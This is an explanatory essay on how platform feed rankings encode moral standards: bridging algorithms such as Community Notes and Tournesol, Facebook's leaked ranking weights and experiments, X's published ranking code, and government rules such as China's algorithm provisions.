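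That is a lot to assume across cultures, since people in one country may give 10s often while people in another almost never do. The platform could correct for this by stretching each group's ratings so that its least favourite post gets 0 and its favourite gets 10. In the three-group example, this changes the winner of the mean over groups from C to B, which leads by 6.33 to 6. But stretching brings back the problem with third posts, because deleting a group's least favourite post changes that group's other scores. It also gives the same 0 to a post that one group finds slightly dull and a post that another finds unbearable.

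### Bridging and the Community Notes formula

Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree. *Community Notes* (2025) explains that the algorithm uses people's past behaviour to work out who tends to disagree with whom.

The best-documented example is Community Notes on X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X shows the successful ones to everybody. The system doesn't rank the feed, but a platform could score posts with the same calculation. In an early version, called Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula with which Twitter replaced that rule:

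predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The global mean reflects how readily people call notes helpful, and the rater intercept reflects how generous a particular rater is. The rater factor is the rater's position on a line, where people who judge notes alike sit close together. The note factor shows which end of the line a note appeals to. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept accounts for the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

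The program starts with only the ratings and adjusts all the other numbers until its predictions match the ratings as closely as possible. Nobody labels raters as left or right. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm learns whichever viewpoints best account for the differences in how people vote.

An invented example shows why the note intercept measures agreement across the divide. The global mean is 0.2. Every rater has an intercept of 0, meaning they are all equally generous, and a factor of either +1 or −1. Two notes, one partisan and one bridging, get 100 ratings each. The partisan note gets 90 ratings from the +1 side, all helpful, and 10 from the −1 side, all unhelpful. For the bridging note, 90% of the ratings from each side are helpful. Both notes are 90% helpful overall, so both would have passed the old test.

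| | Note intercept | Note factor | Prediction for the +1 side | Prediction for the −1 side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Bridging note | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.7 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.7 − 0 = 0.9 |

The factor absorbs the disagreement between the sides. The partisan note's extra supporters on the +1 side do nothing for its intercept.

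If only people on the +1 side have rated a note, and they all call it helpful, its intercept and factor must add up to 0.8, but the ratings don't determine how to split that sum. The split depends on a penalty on large numbers, which Wojcik and colleagues made five times heavier for intercepts than for factors. As a result, the intercept is about 0.13 and the factor about 0.67, whereas equal penalties would make both 0.4. A high intercept therefore requires approval from people with different factors.

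The difference between 0.4 and 0.13 matters because a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to be published. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), it also needs a factor between −0.5 and 0.5 and must meet other conditions, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X also runs several other models. A note's status can change until X locks it two weeks after the note's creation.

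X published only 10.7% of the notes created between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Meta, which built its own notes system from X's open-source algorithm, reported in September 2025 that it published about 6% of its notes.

One reason is that whether a note passes the threshold depends on how many ratings it has as well as how good they are. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the intercept works like adding about nine neutral ratings to every note. To reach an intercept of 0.40, a note with 10 ratings needs them to exceed the predictions of the rest of the formula by an average of 0.76, while a note with 100 ratings needs an average of only 0.44. Among 529,847 waiting notes that had met every other condition of the main model, a third would pass if they received enough more ratings like those they already had. Many never get them because raters lose interest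 within a day or so.

Under this formula, a favourable rating can also make a note lose its place. Suppose a note with 50 ratings is just above the threshold, and one more person rates it slightly more favourably than predicted. The total rises, but so does the number of ratings it is divided by, and the intercept can fall from 0.400 to 0.397, below the threshold. Laprevotte proposes publishing any note that, on both sides of the divide, has support at least as strong and opposition at least as weak as five notes published earlier. An extra favourable rating can then never count against a note. Applied to X's past data alongside the existing system, the rule would have added 35,945 notes. Randomly chosen raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published, though less helpful than X's published notes overall.

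There is decent evidence that the formula does what its designers wanted. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a misleading tweet with a note chosen by the formula were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. Democrats and Republicans both found the formula's notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about 3 and 10 percentage points respectively. The 41% is probably too high, because the company used this survey to choose among several candidate algorithms. In a new survey in April 2022, which included some notes from just below the threshold, the figure was 26%.

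### Tournesol's comparisons

Tournesol, a project run by a Swiss association, uses a different method to score YouTube videos. A user picks two videos and moves a slider between −10 and 10 to show which one they would recommend more widely, and by how much. Users are judging what other people should see, so their answers may differ from what they would click on themselves.

Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) explain in *Solidago* how the program turns these comparisons into scores. It first gives each user a private set of scores that best fits their comparisons, using a model related to those that rank chess players. If a user's scores for two videos differ by 1, the model predicts that the user will set the slider about 3 steps from the middle. For a difference of 3, it predicts about 7 steps. Comparing a video more favourably can never lower its score in that user's set. The program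 then puts everyone's scores on a common scale, because some people use the ends of the slider far more than others. It calibrates this scale on up to 100 of the most active trusted users.

Cheating can have the most effect when users' scores are combined. One absurdly high score can shift an ordinary mean a long way, but Tournesol's rule limits how hard each person can pull on the result, however extreme their score. The limit depends on the person's voting right, a number up to 1. A further term acts like a spring, holding the result near zero unless enough people pull it away. Hoang and colleagues prove that, if everything else stays fixed, one person with a full voting right can move a video's score by at most 0.1, which is at most 10 points on the public scale of −100 to 100.

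Limiting each person's influence doesn't work if one person can open a thousand accounts. Tournesol therefore trusts users with email addresses from organizations that control who gets one, such as the World Health Organization, and lets trusted users vouch for others. Untrusted users still have some say, but the program caps their total influence on each video. This is a sensible security measure, but it also gives people who work for recognized institutions an initial advantage.

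Tournesol also leans towards consensus. Its combined score is close to the 20th percentile, the level that about 80% of the voting weight meets or exceeds. Most users will never notice the choice of percentile, but it can put any of the three posts in the three-group example first. At the 20th percentile, B wins with 6, against 2 for A and 4 for C. At the 50th, A would win with 9, and at the 80th, C would win with 10.

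By the time Hoang and colleagues described the system, over 10,000 volunteers had made more than 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, or only about five comparisons per video. The project shows that a community can run such a rule, but its scores can't be taken to represent the judgement of YouTube's audience.

### Does bridging reward blandness?

Critics complain that bridging favours uncontroversial content, and the publication rates support them. In *Two Fault Lines* (2026), Andreou and Sirivianos sorted X's notes by topic and found that 27.2% of notes about scams were published, compared with 7.4% on elections, 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. The words most typical of published bridging notes included "giveaway" and "airdrop", terms common in cryptocurrency fraud. In its *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), the Institute for Strategic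 Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, describes a "paradox of consensus". People may trust the notes partly because the notes avoid the hardest subjects, so taking on more controversial posts could erode that trust.

Defenders can reply that the system is cautious on purpose. Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing some good notes to publishing bad ones, and a partisan note under a partisan post might make matters worse. This is a good defence of Community Notes but a weaker one for a feed. If a note fails, the original post stays where it was, but a feed shows a post to fewer people if it fails a bridging test, and that post may be an accurate report of a scandal that embarrasses one party.

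A feed could deal with this by making bridging one weight among several. *Community by Design* (2025) instead proposes keeping divisive posts and pairing them with balancing content. Bridging feeds also need not be bland in practice. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feeds, several designed for bridging, and found a small average fall in affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other.

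### One line of division

The Community Notes formula gives each person a single factor, so it can represent only one line of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings with two factors. The second factor reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret one line as left versus right and the other as trust versus distrust of institutions.

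The second line seems to affect publication. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right. X published 71.5% of those that also barely divided people on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. X may have been right to hold the others back, since their intercepts were also low in the two-factor model. Adding a factor would therefore not be enough to get them published. Somebody would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or only one.

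In other countries, the line along which a bridging algorithm places raters may not reflect the division that matters. In the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an expert gives the example of a country divided between liberals and conservatives whose raters disagree most about a soccer star. The algorithm would then look for agreement between the star's fans and critics. The Board recommended extreme caution in countries where the divisions behind political violence don't fit a simple line. Experts also told the Board that it is technically possible for a bridging algorithm to use several lines at once.

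More lines won't help where there are too few raters. X's data from June 2026 contained only 1,921 Greek-script notes with enough ratings to score. X published 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% of all such notes worldwide. But Greek notes received about half as many ratings, and when Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for this, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%. Of the ten language communities they studied, only Hindi stayed below the worldwide rate after the adjustment.

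### A minority that both sides dislike

A more serious moral objection is that two sides can agree because they share a prejudice. Suppose the left and the right each have 50 raters, including five from a minority that everyone else despises. With a global mean of 0.2, as before, a note that insults the minority gets 90% helpful ratings on each side and an intercept of 0.7. A note by minority members describing real mistreatment gets 10% on each side and an intercept of −0.1. That is below −0.08, the level at which, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the system labels a note unhelpful. Because minority members are spread evenly along the main line, the formula treats their dissent as noise.

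The Oversight Board also warns that prejudice against a minority could itself be the "bridge" between larger groups. A group of South Asian organizations gave the Board some evidence of this from India, though the Board says the extent of the problem is hard to know. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows a related weakness in recommender systems built on similar mathematics, which can fail to learn what a small group likes and so suppress its content. The paper also shows that deliberate support from members of the majority may correct this.

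Ranking by the mean over users would be just as bad for the minority as bridging. Any rule that gives every group a veto also gives one to the prejudiced groups. For example, ranking by the lowest group rating would stop the insult, because the minority would give it a 0, but it would also bury the complaint, because the other groups would give that a 0.

A better answer for feeds is to divide their many places among the groups instead of giving them all to the winners under one rule. In a feed of ten posts, the platform could let the large, middle and small groups in the earlier example choose six, three and one. The small group's complaint would then be seen even if nobody else approved of it. The platform would still have to decide which group gets the top place.

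### Strategic rating

All of these examples assume that people rate honestly, but they often have reason not to. In the three-group example, the middle group wants C to win. If it rates both A and B at 0, the means over users fall to 5.5 for A and 4.2 for B, and C wins with 5.9. The large group can retaliate by giving C a 0. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no design removes this temptation entirely. If a voting procedure doesn't involve chance and has three or more possible winners, either one person decides the result or somebody's best vote sometimes depends on how others vote.

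Rules that require broad agreement are particularly easy to block. Under the 20th-percentile rule, B wins when everyone votes honestly, but the middle group can bring B's score down to 0 by itself. Any bloc with more than 20% of the voting weight can do the same to any post.

People do this on Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes how Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note refuting the claim reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The channel asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and a second one.

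*Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists several defences X has added, including a search for cliques of accounts that rate together and a waiting period to gather more ratings before a note's status settles. Some defences also affect honest raters. The original Birdwatch system ignored raters who matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. This removed careless and hostile raters, but also people who were often in the minority, and it gave everyone else a reason to guess what the majority would think. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes weighting raters by how consistent they are instead of how often they agree with the majority.

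Rules that make content harder to block also tend to make it easier to push through. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's system, but only 5.6% after the tests added the rule based on earlier notes. The same change raised the share of targeted notes that five accounts working together could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

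## How engineers and executives have set the standard: company records

Employees have usually chosen the signals and weights for a platform's main feed, and executives have approved or blocked changes to them. Hardly any platform has used a vote or a bridging formula to set the standard for that feed. Outsiders know how these decisions were made from leaked documents, company announcements, interviews and, in X's case, published code.

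Facebook's record is the fullest, because in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, shared more than 1,300 internal documents. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, describes how they redacted the documents and published them in batches with help from outside experts. The documents are good evidence of what staff knew and argued about, since employees were writing for each other and not for the public. They are weaker evidence of how common each problem was, because Haugen had worked on the civic integrity team, which dealt with harm. A memo that proposes a change also doesn't prove that the company made it.

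### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from focusing on relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that posts from friends and family and posts that started conversations would rank above posts from publishers, but he did not give the weights.

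Zuckerberg justified the change by citing research that suggested passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends. The leaked documents also show a business motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. One employee said in a training video that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and then gave the business reasons. Both motives may have been sincere, but counting comments would only measure activity, and a company concerned with well-being would also check whether users felt better.

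Staff had little more than a month to turn "meaningful" into numbers. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts the authors would write. A comment's weight therefore depended partly on how well comments kept people posting. These were the points for early 2018:

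| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz instead put some RSVPs at 30.) A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different words or similar units. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

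The survey respondents had said that it mattered more whom they interacted with than how. The multipliers only partly reflect this. Suppose 20 strangers each write a long comment under a political post. Each comment is worth 30 points, multiplied by 0.3 because the commenters are strangers, so together they earn 180 points. A family photo with 40 likes and four long comments from friends gets full points for each but earns only 160, so it counts as less meaningful than the strangers' quarrel. A cruel reply also earned as many points as a kind one of the same length. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the survey work looked limited, because the company's note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

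Hagey and Horwitz report that the change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures, slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive posts were doing best. Political parties in several countries later told Facebook that they had become more negative in response to the change.

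The company did adjust the standard by country. In April 2018 staff found that relying on the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. Metz gives growth as the reason and doesn't mention any difference in moral outlook. Staff also knew of cultural differences that the weights didn't reflect. In December 2019, when a "haha" reaction still earned as many points as "love", an employee pointed out that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

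Zuckerberg's role is clearest in a dispute over reshares. One component of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the model expected people further along a chain of reshares to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that weakening this component reduced false content, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook weakened it for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further. After briefing Zuckerberg, she reported that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier in the name of well-being, but protecting the metric now took priority over further reducing false content.

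### The angry reaction

Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" buttons beside the like button in 2016. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstruct how much the angry reaction counted in ranking posts.

| Date | Value of "angry", in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | The same |
| 2018 | 4 | The same |
| 2020 | 1.5 | The same |
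| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" rise to 2 |

Facebook staff reasoned that choosing an emoji reaction took more effort than clicking like and showed a stronger response. In public the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". At one point Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry reaction to signal dislike, although this made Facebook show them more posts like the ones they disliked.

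By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts, false health claims and low-quality political news. Employees proposed cutting the reaction's weight that year. Others resisted, and some of their reasons were good. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that anger people might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. The company dropped a plan for worldwide change at the last minute because, as a staff member later explained, it had chosen caution over distinguishing between emotions. Giving every emotion five points made posts that caused outrage more prominent than posts that people merely liked, even though equal weights look even-handed.

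Metz found that before the final step to zero, staff had been choosing between 0 and 0.5, and had asked the communications department which was more "externally defendable". Staff had argued for years over a trade-off between limiting harmful content and keeping users active, but company data scientists found none in this case. Afterwards, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

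Critics of the coverage have a point about proportion. Wolfe (2021) argues that news organizations that condemn Facebook for exploiting outrage also make money from it. The angry reaction was also the rarest, with 429 million uses a week in 2020, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points per reaction, anger would have supplied under 2% of the total points from those three buttons. That share is small across the whole feed, but angry reactions clustered on political and health posts, where the weight could matter a lot.

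Besides the problem with weights, a data scientist discovered in 2019 that Facebook's post scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. Facebook usually penalized a suspect post by halving its score, which still left a post with a billion points at the top of the feed. An outsider who had read only the company's policy on downranking could not have known that it sometimes had no effect.

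### Asking users which news to trust

In the same month as the 2018 change, Facebook let its users set part of the standard. Mosseri (2018) announced that the feed would favour news publishers that "the community" rated as trustworthy in a representative survey of American users. The company had considered relying on experts, but Seetharaman (2018), in *Facebook to Rank News Sources by Quality to Battle Misinformation*, reports that it found massive disagreement among media organizations about what makes a publication credible. Zuckerberg was also uncomfortable with Facebook making the judgement itself.

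In the survey, Facebook asked users whether they recognized a website and how much they trusted it, on a five-point scale from "entirely" to "not at all" (Nieman Lab, 2018). The moral choice lay mostly in how Facebook combined the answers. Mosseri explained that "broadly trusted" meant trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits. This is a form of bridging, so an outlet that half the country trusts and the other half distrusts scores badly. He called the result an important signal with limited coverage, because it did not affect publishers on which Facebook had no data.

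Many journalists thought the plan naive. David Rand, a psychologist then at Yale, was also sceptical at first, but the study that Nieman Lab covered found that such a survey could be quite effective against misinformation if Facebook counted the answers of people who had never heard of a site, as Rand and his colleague Gordon Pennycook recommended. Most people distrust unfamiliar sites, and most sites that invent news are unfamiliar. Counting these answers could also penalise honest new local papers, because few people know them yet.

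Facebook extended the ranking change to India, Brazil and five European countries during 2018, but later departed from users' judgement. As false claims of fraud spread in the days after the American presidential election of November 2020, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that mainstream outlets such as CNN became more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said the company had never planned to make the change permanent.

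### The "bad for the world" experiment

The same month, Facebook engineers and data scientists posted the results of a more ambitious attempt to use people's moral judgements. Roose and colleagues base their account of it on an internal summary.

The company had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to answer "bad for the world" about posts that reached many people, which alarmed some of the staff. This pattern suggested that the ranking was not doing what users wanted.

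The team could not survey users about every post, so it trained a model to predict their answers. Staff called the model's output P(Bad for the World). Roddy Lindsay, a technology entrepreneur, explains in The Information that this is the probability that a user would rate a post as bad for the world. Facebook then demoted posts that the model predicted users would rate that way.

In early tests the demotion made objectionable posts less visible. It also reduced "sessions", the number of times people opened Facebook, a measure executives watched closely. The team concluded, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". They then tested a weaker penalty on a larger set of posts. More objectionable content stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and the company approved this version.

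In an invented example of such a change, the strong version cuts a post's score by 80% if the predicted chance of a "bad" rating is above 0.8, while the weak version cuts it by 30% if the chance is above 0.5.

| | Chance of a "bad" rating | Score without demotion | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rumour | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Political rant | 0.6 | 7 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Recipe | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

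The strong version moves the rumour to the bottom. The weak version affects more posts but leaves the rumour first, and its main effect is to move the rant just below the recipe. Facebook's real thresholds and penalties are not public.

In this experiment, the surveyed users judged which posts were bad, but Facebook's staff chose the question, which is ambiguous. A user might call an accurate report of a massacre "bad for the world" because massacres are bad, or good because people ought to know. Like averaging and bridging, the model can also demote a minority's complaints if most respondents share a prejudice against that minority. A fair test across cultures would require knowing who answered in each country, and the newspaper's account doesn't break down the respondents.

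Users' judgement counted only within a limit, which can be written as a simple rule:

reduce "bad for the world" posts as far as possible, provided that sessions do not fall

Under this rule, no improvement in the feed justifies any measurable loss of visits. Facebook may not have applied it so strictly. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over decisions. But according to the summary, the loss of sessions was the reason for trying something else, and the version that passed had no such loss.

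Roose and colleagues don't name a person who set the limit. Executives most likely set it in advance by making sessions a measure of success, and the engineers worked within it. Zuckerberg's condition on the reshare proposal that April worked the same way, but with MSI instead of sessions. This kind of control leaves little evidence, because employees learn which results will pass and no executive has to overrule them. In a leaked post about a related penalty on reshares, a staff member warned that the company still seemed to judge experiments by total engagement. If so, any team whose change brought the suppressed posts back would get credit for the extra engagement.

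Facebook could defend the limit by saying that people who open the app less often are getting less out of it. But the survey respondents were judging effects on the world, and they may well enjoy a post they think harms others. Lindsay thinks the company should have accepted a short-term loss to be more socially responsible.

### What companies have learned about other signals

Whether such a loss can be avoided depends partly on how long one waits. Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used public evidence and a one-day workshop with people from companies and universities to review what the industry has learned about signals other than engagement. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back. But adding measures of a post's quality, or surveys asking whether people want to see a particular post, can keep even more of them. They also found evidence that approval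 from a diverse set of users is a useful sign of quality.

This weakens the common view that a company must choose between profit and decency, at least for some changes. Facebook, for example, lost no activity when it set the angry reaction's weight to zero. But the conflict remains, because a company that adds quality signals because they improve retention will stop adding them when they no longer do. Cunningham and colleagues also found that ranking changes could alter how often people reported experiences such as harassment, but seldom moved well-being or polarization enough for an ordinary company experiment to detect. Companies tend to give sessions priority because they are easier to measure than polarization.

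### X's stated objective and its published code

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X, has stated the feed's objective mostly in his own short posts. In January 2025 he wrote that the aim was to maximize "unregretted user-seconds", and that too much negative content was adding to the time people spent but not to the time they were glad to have spent. That October, Social Media Today reported, he announced that Grok, the language model made by his company xAI, would read every post and watch every video to match users with what they would find most interesting. By the following summer, he and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, thought the algorithm needed rethinking again, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

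Time without regret and interest are different standards, because a person can be very interested in a fight and later regret watching it. Musk's posts are evidence of what he wanted people to think he was aiming for, and perhaps of what he told his engineers. The published code is better evidence of what they built.

According to the documentation X released, the main feed draws on two pools of posts. A component named Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, finds posts from everyone else and then ranks both pools together. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X explained in an earlier release that engineers had adapted it from the published code of Grok-1. Phoenix uses a user's past likes, replies and shares to predict how likely the user is to take each of those actions on a new post, much as a chatbot uses the words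 so far to predict the next one. The published weights then turn these predictions into a score.

"Ranked by Grok" can therefore mean two things. A language model can read a post and judge whether it is thoughtful or cruel, and it could follow a written instruction to favour one over the other. A model built like Grok that predicts clicks takes no such instruction, and its moral standard still lies in the weights on its predictions. The central formula in X's code works the second way. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Mehmet Aras describes other judgements around this formula: guesses about the viewer, assessments of posts, scores for replies, and items that the program inserts after the ranking.

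X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most heuristics, the rules of thumb that engineers used to write. TechSpot's *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days* (2026) reported that Musk's stated goal was a "purely AI" system. That describes the predictions at most. People still choose how much a reply counts compared with a report, and they have changed those weights. According to the newsletter Hello AI, the weight on a report was about −369 in the code that Twitter published in 2023 and −234 in August 2026. The model behind the predictions also changed between those dates, so the smaller penalty does not prove that X has become more tolerant of offensive posts.

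The published weights include two signals of regret, predicted taps on "not interested" and predicted reports. Both capture regret only when a user acts on it immediately. Someone who closes the app at 2 a.m. and wishes they had gone to bed leaves neither signal.

Published code shows the form of the rule but not the reasons for it, and outsiders can't confirm that X's servers run the same version. Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish all the recommendation code within seven days and again every four weeks, but X didn't publish the working weights until August. Still, X discloses much more than Meta, its largest rival. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, says that the system scores about 500 posts for each user. It also lists many of the system's predictions, such as whether the user will scroll past a post. It says the posts at the top are those predicted to provide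 the most value, but it gives no weights, so readers can't tell what Meta counts as valuable.

### The people who write the rules

Employees bring their own assumptions to this work. For *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed people who had written the early content rules at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. She found that American lawyers trained in the First Amendment's free-speech tradition had overseen much of the work. Facebook's early moderators had a short list of things to delete, including Hitler and naked people, and otherwise relied on their instincts. This worked tolerably while the moderators had similar backgrounds, but once Facebook had users and moderators all over the world, the moderators' instincts diverged and the company had to write detailed rules.

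Klonick's interviews show how a national standard can become a global one without anybody intending it. Interviews are good for recovering assumptions that people seldom write down at the time, although former staff tend to remember their own decisions kindly. Because Klonick studied content removal, her interviews don't show who chose the weights in a feed.

Engineers may also have a professional bias towards what they can measure. In *Project HERMES*, the Slovak research institute KInIT ran workshops on recommender systems with developers, business staff and outsiders. Participants rated 31 values, using a list inspired by that of Stray and colleagues, and then discussed scenarios in which the values conflicted. Developers favoured transparency, accuracy and explainability, which they could turn into technical requirements, and often struggled with broader social concerns. Business staff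 emphasized the organization's goals, and outsiders cared more about well-being and effects on society. KInIT gives no numbers for this pattern, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The workshops also used a method for turning values into designs, in which a value leads to a norm, the norm to a requirement, and the requirement to a technical solution. Care for vulnerable users, for instance, might lead to the norm that a feed shouldn't push dieting videos at people with eating disorders, then to a requirement to limit such videos, and finally to a classifier and a weight. A value that doesn't make it through every step will have no effect on the ranking. Developers who prefer measurable values are being practical, but their preference favors "accuracy" over "dignity".

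At Facebook, too, engineers shared control over ranking. In a leaked post from late 2020, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a departing employee wrote that the public policy team, which also handled relations with governments, usually reviewed significant ranking changes and often blocked those that could hurt powerful political actors. The post quotes a complaint by Facebook's former security chief that, outside the United States, local heads of policy generally came from the ruling party and rarely from disadvantaged ethnic groups, religions or castes. If he was right, Facebook had a way to adapt its standard to local values, but relied mostly on people from the ruling party to do it.

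Roose and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States. Facebook had built a tool to demote "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract a flood of hateful comments. Two people with knowledge of the discussions said the company limited it to groups after policy staff concluded that on pages it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen denied that politics was the reason. He argued that the tool could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could get a page demoted by spamming it with abuse. Both objections are serious, and leaked records can't establish which reason led to the decision.

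### The Oversight Board

Meta, formerly Facebook, has an outside check on some of its moral decisions. The Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, can overrule the company on whether an individual post stays up, and Meta has committed to obeying those rulings. The Board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta may decline them.

The Board has little power over ranking. It can examine a removed post, the rule behind the removal and the author's complaint, but a weight in a feed affects billions of placements at once, and there may be no single decision to appeal. The departing employee expected the Board to have little effect because its binding power did not extend to ranking changes. A colleague replied that Facebook could delegate more to the Board, including ranking changes and even writing the content rules.

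Neither the mathematics nor the engineering prevents this. The Board could, for example, have the right to see the weights and approve the limit on lost sessions. Its advice on Community Notes shows it can deal with the design of an algorithm as well as individual posts. But Meta requested that advice and was free to ignore it.

### The case for company discretion, and against it

Speed is the most practical argument for leaving the standard to companies. After the 2020 election Facebook changed its news ranking within days, and after the Capitol riot in January 2021 it cut the maximum weight of live video from 600 to 60. A citizens' assembly would have needed longer than that just to choose its members. Companies also have knowledge that nobody else has. Only somebody inside Facebook could have noticed that a post with a score of a billion still ranks above everything else after its score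 is halved.

Companies can also claim a right to edit their feeds, just as a newspaper chooses its front page without public approval. A government that could dictate a feed's order would have a powerful means of censorship, and even people who dislike Zuckerberg's or Musk's choices may prefer them to their own interior ministry's.

These arguments support less discretion than companies have. Emergencies justify temporary powers, but Facebook had kept the live-video weight at 600 in ordinary times to promote a new product. Expertise lets a company predict how many sessions it will lose from a demotion, but an engineer in California has no more authority than a user in Myanmar to decide how many sessions a less harmful feed is worth.

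The comparison with newspapers is the strongest of the three, but editors' choices are visible on the page, where readers and rivals can criticize them. For three years Facebook's users did not know that an angry-face reaction counted as much as several likes, and people who clicked it in protest were helping to spread the post.

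## How governments set the standard: laws, court rulings and orders

Governments have begun to limit how freely companies can design their feeds, but they differ in how much of the moral standard they write themselves. China names values that companies must promote. The European Union requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce harm that their ranking could do. In the United States, the Constitution mostly protects the platform's own choice. Other measures change which feed people see first, or who owns the company, without changing the values.

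Legal texts are good evidence of what officials can demand, but not of what users see, which depends on how companies comply and whether anybody checks.

### China: values written into the law

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The provisions define neither phrase, but Chinese officials use "positive energy" for uplifting content that reflects well on the country and its leadership.

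Earlier draft rules, from 2019, show more clearly what the regulator wanted. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*, the content they encouraged included Xi Jinping Thought, party policy, and material showing the country's economic and social development. Their examples of harmful content included sexually suggestive posts, displays of wealth and celebrity gossip.

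Article 11 of the 2022 provisions requires companies to present material that fits mainstream values on front pages, hot search lists, topic lists and pop-up windows. A company could comply by reserving a few prominent places for its editors to fill, without changing the formula that ranks each user's personal feed. Weibo, a microblogging platform, had already done something like this in 2018. After criticism that it promoted vulgar content, it suspended its hot search and hot topics lists for a week. It restored them with a section called "The New Era", which recommended topics such as the party's anti-corruption inspections and China's contribution to world economic growth.

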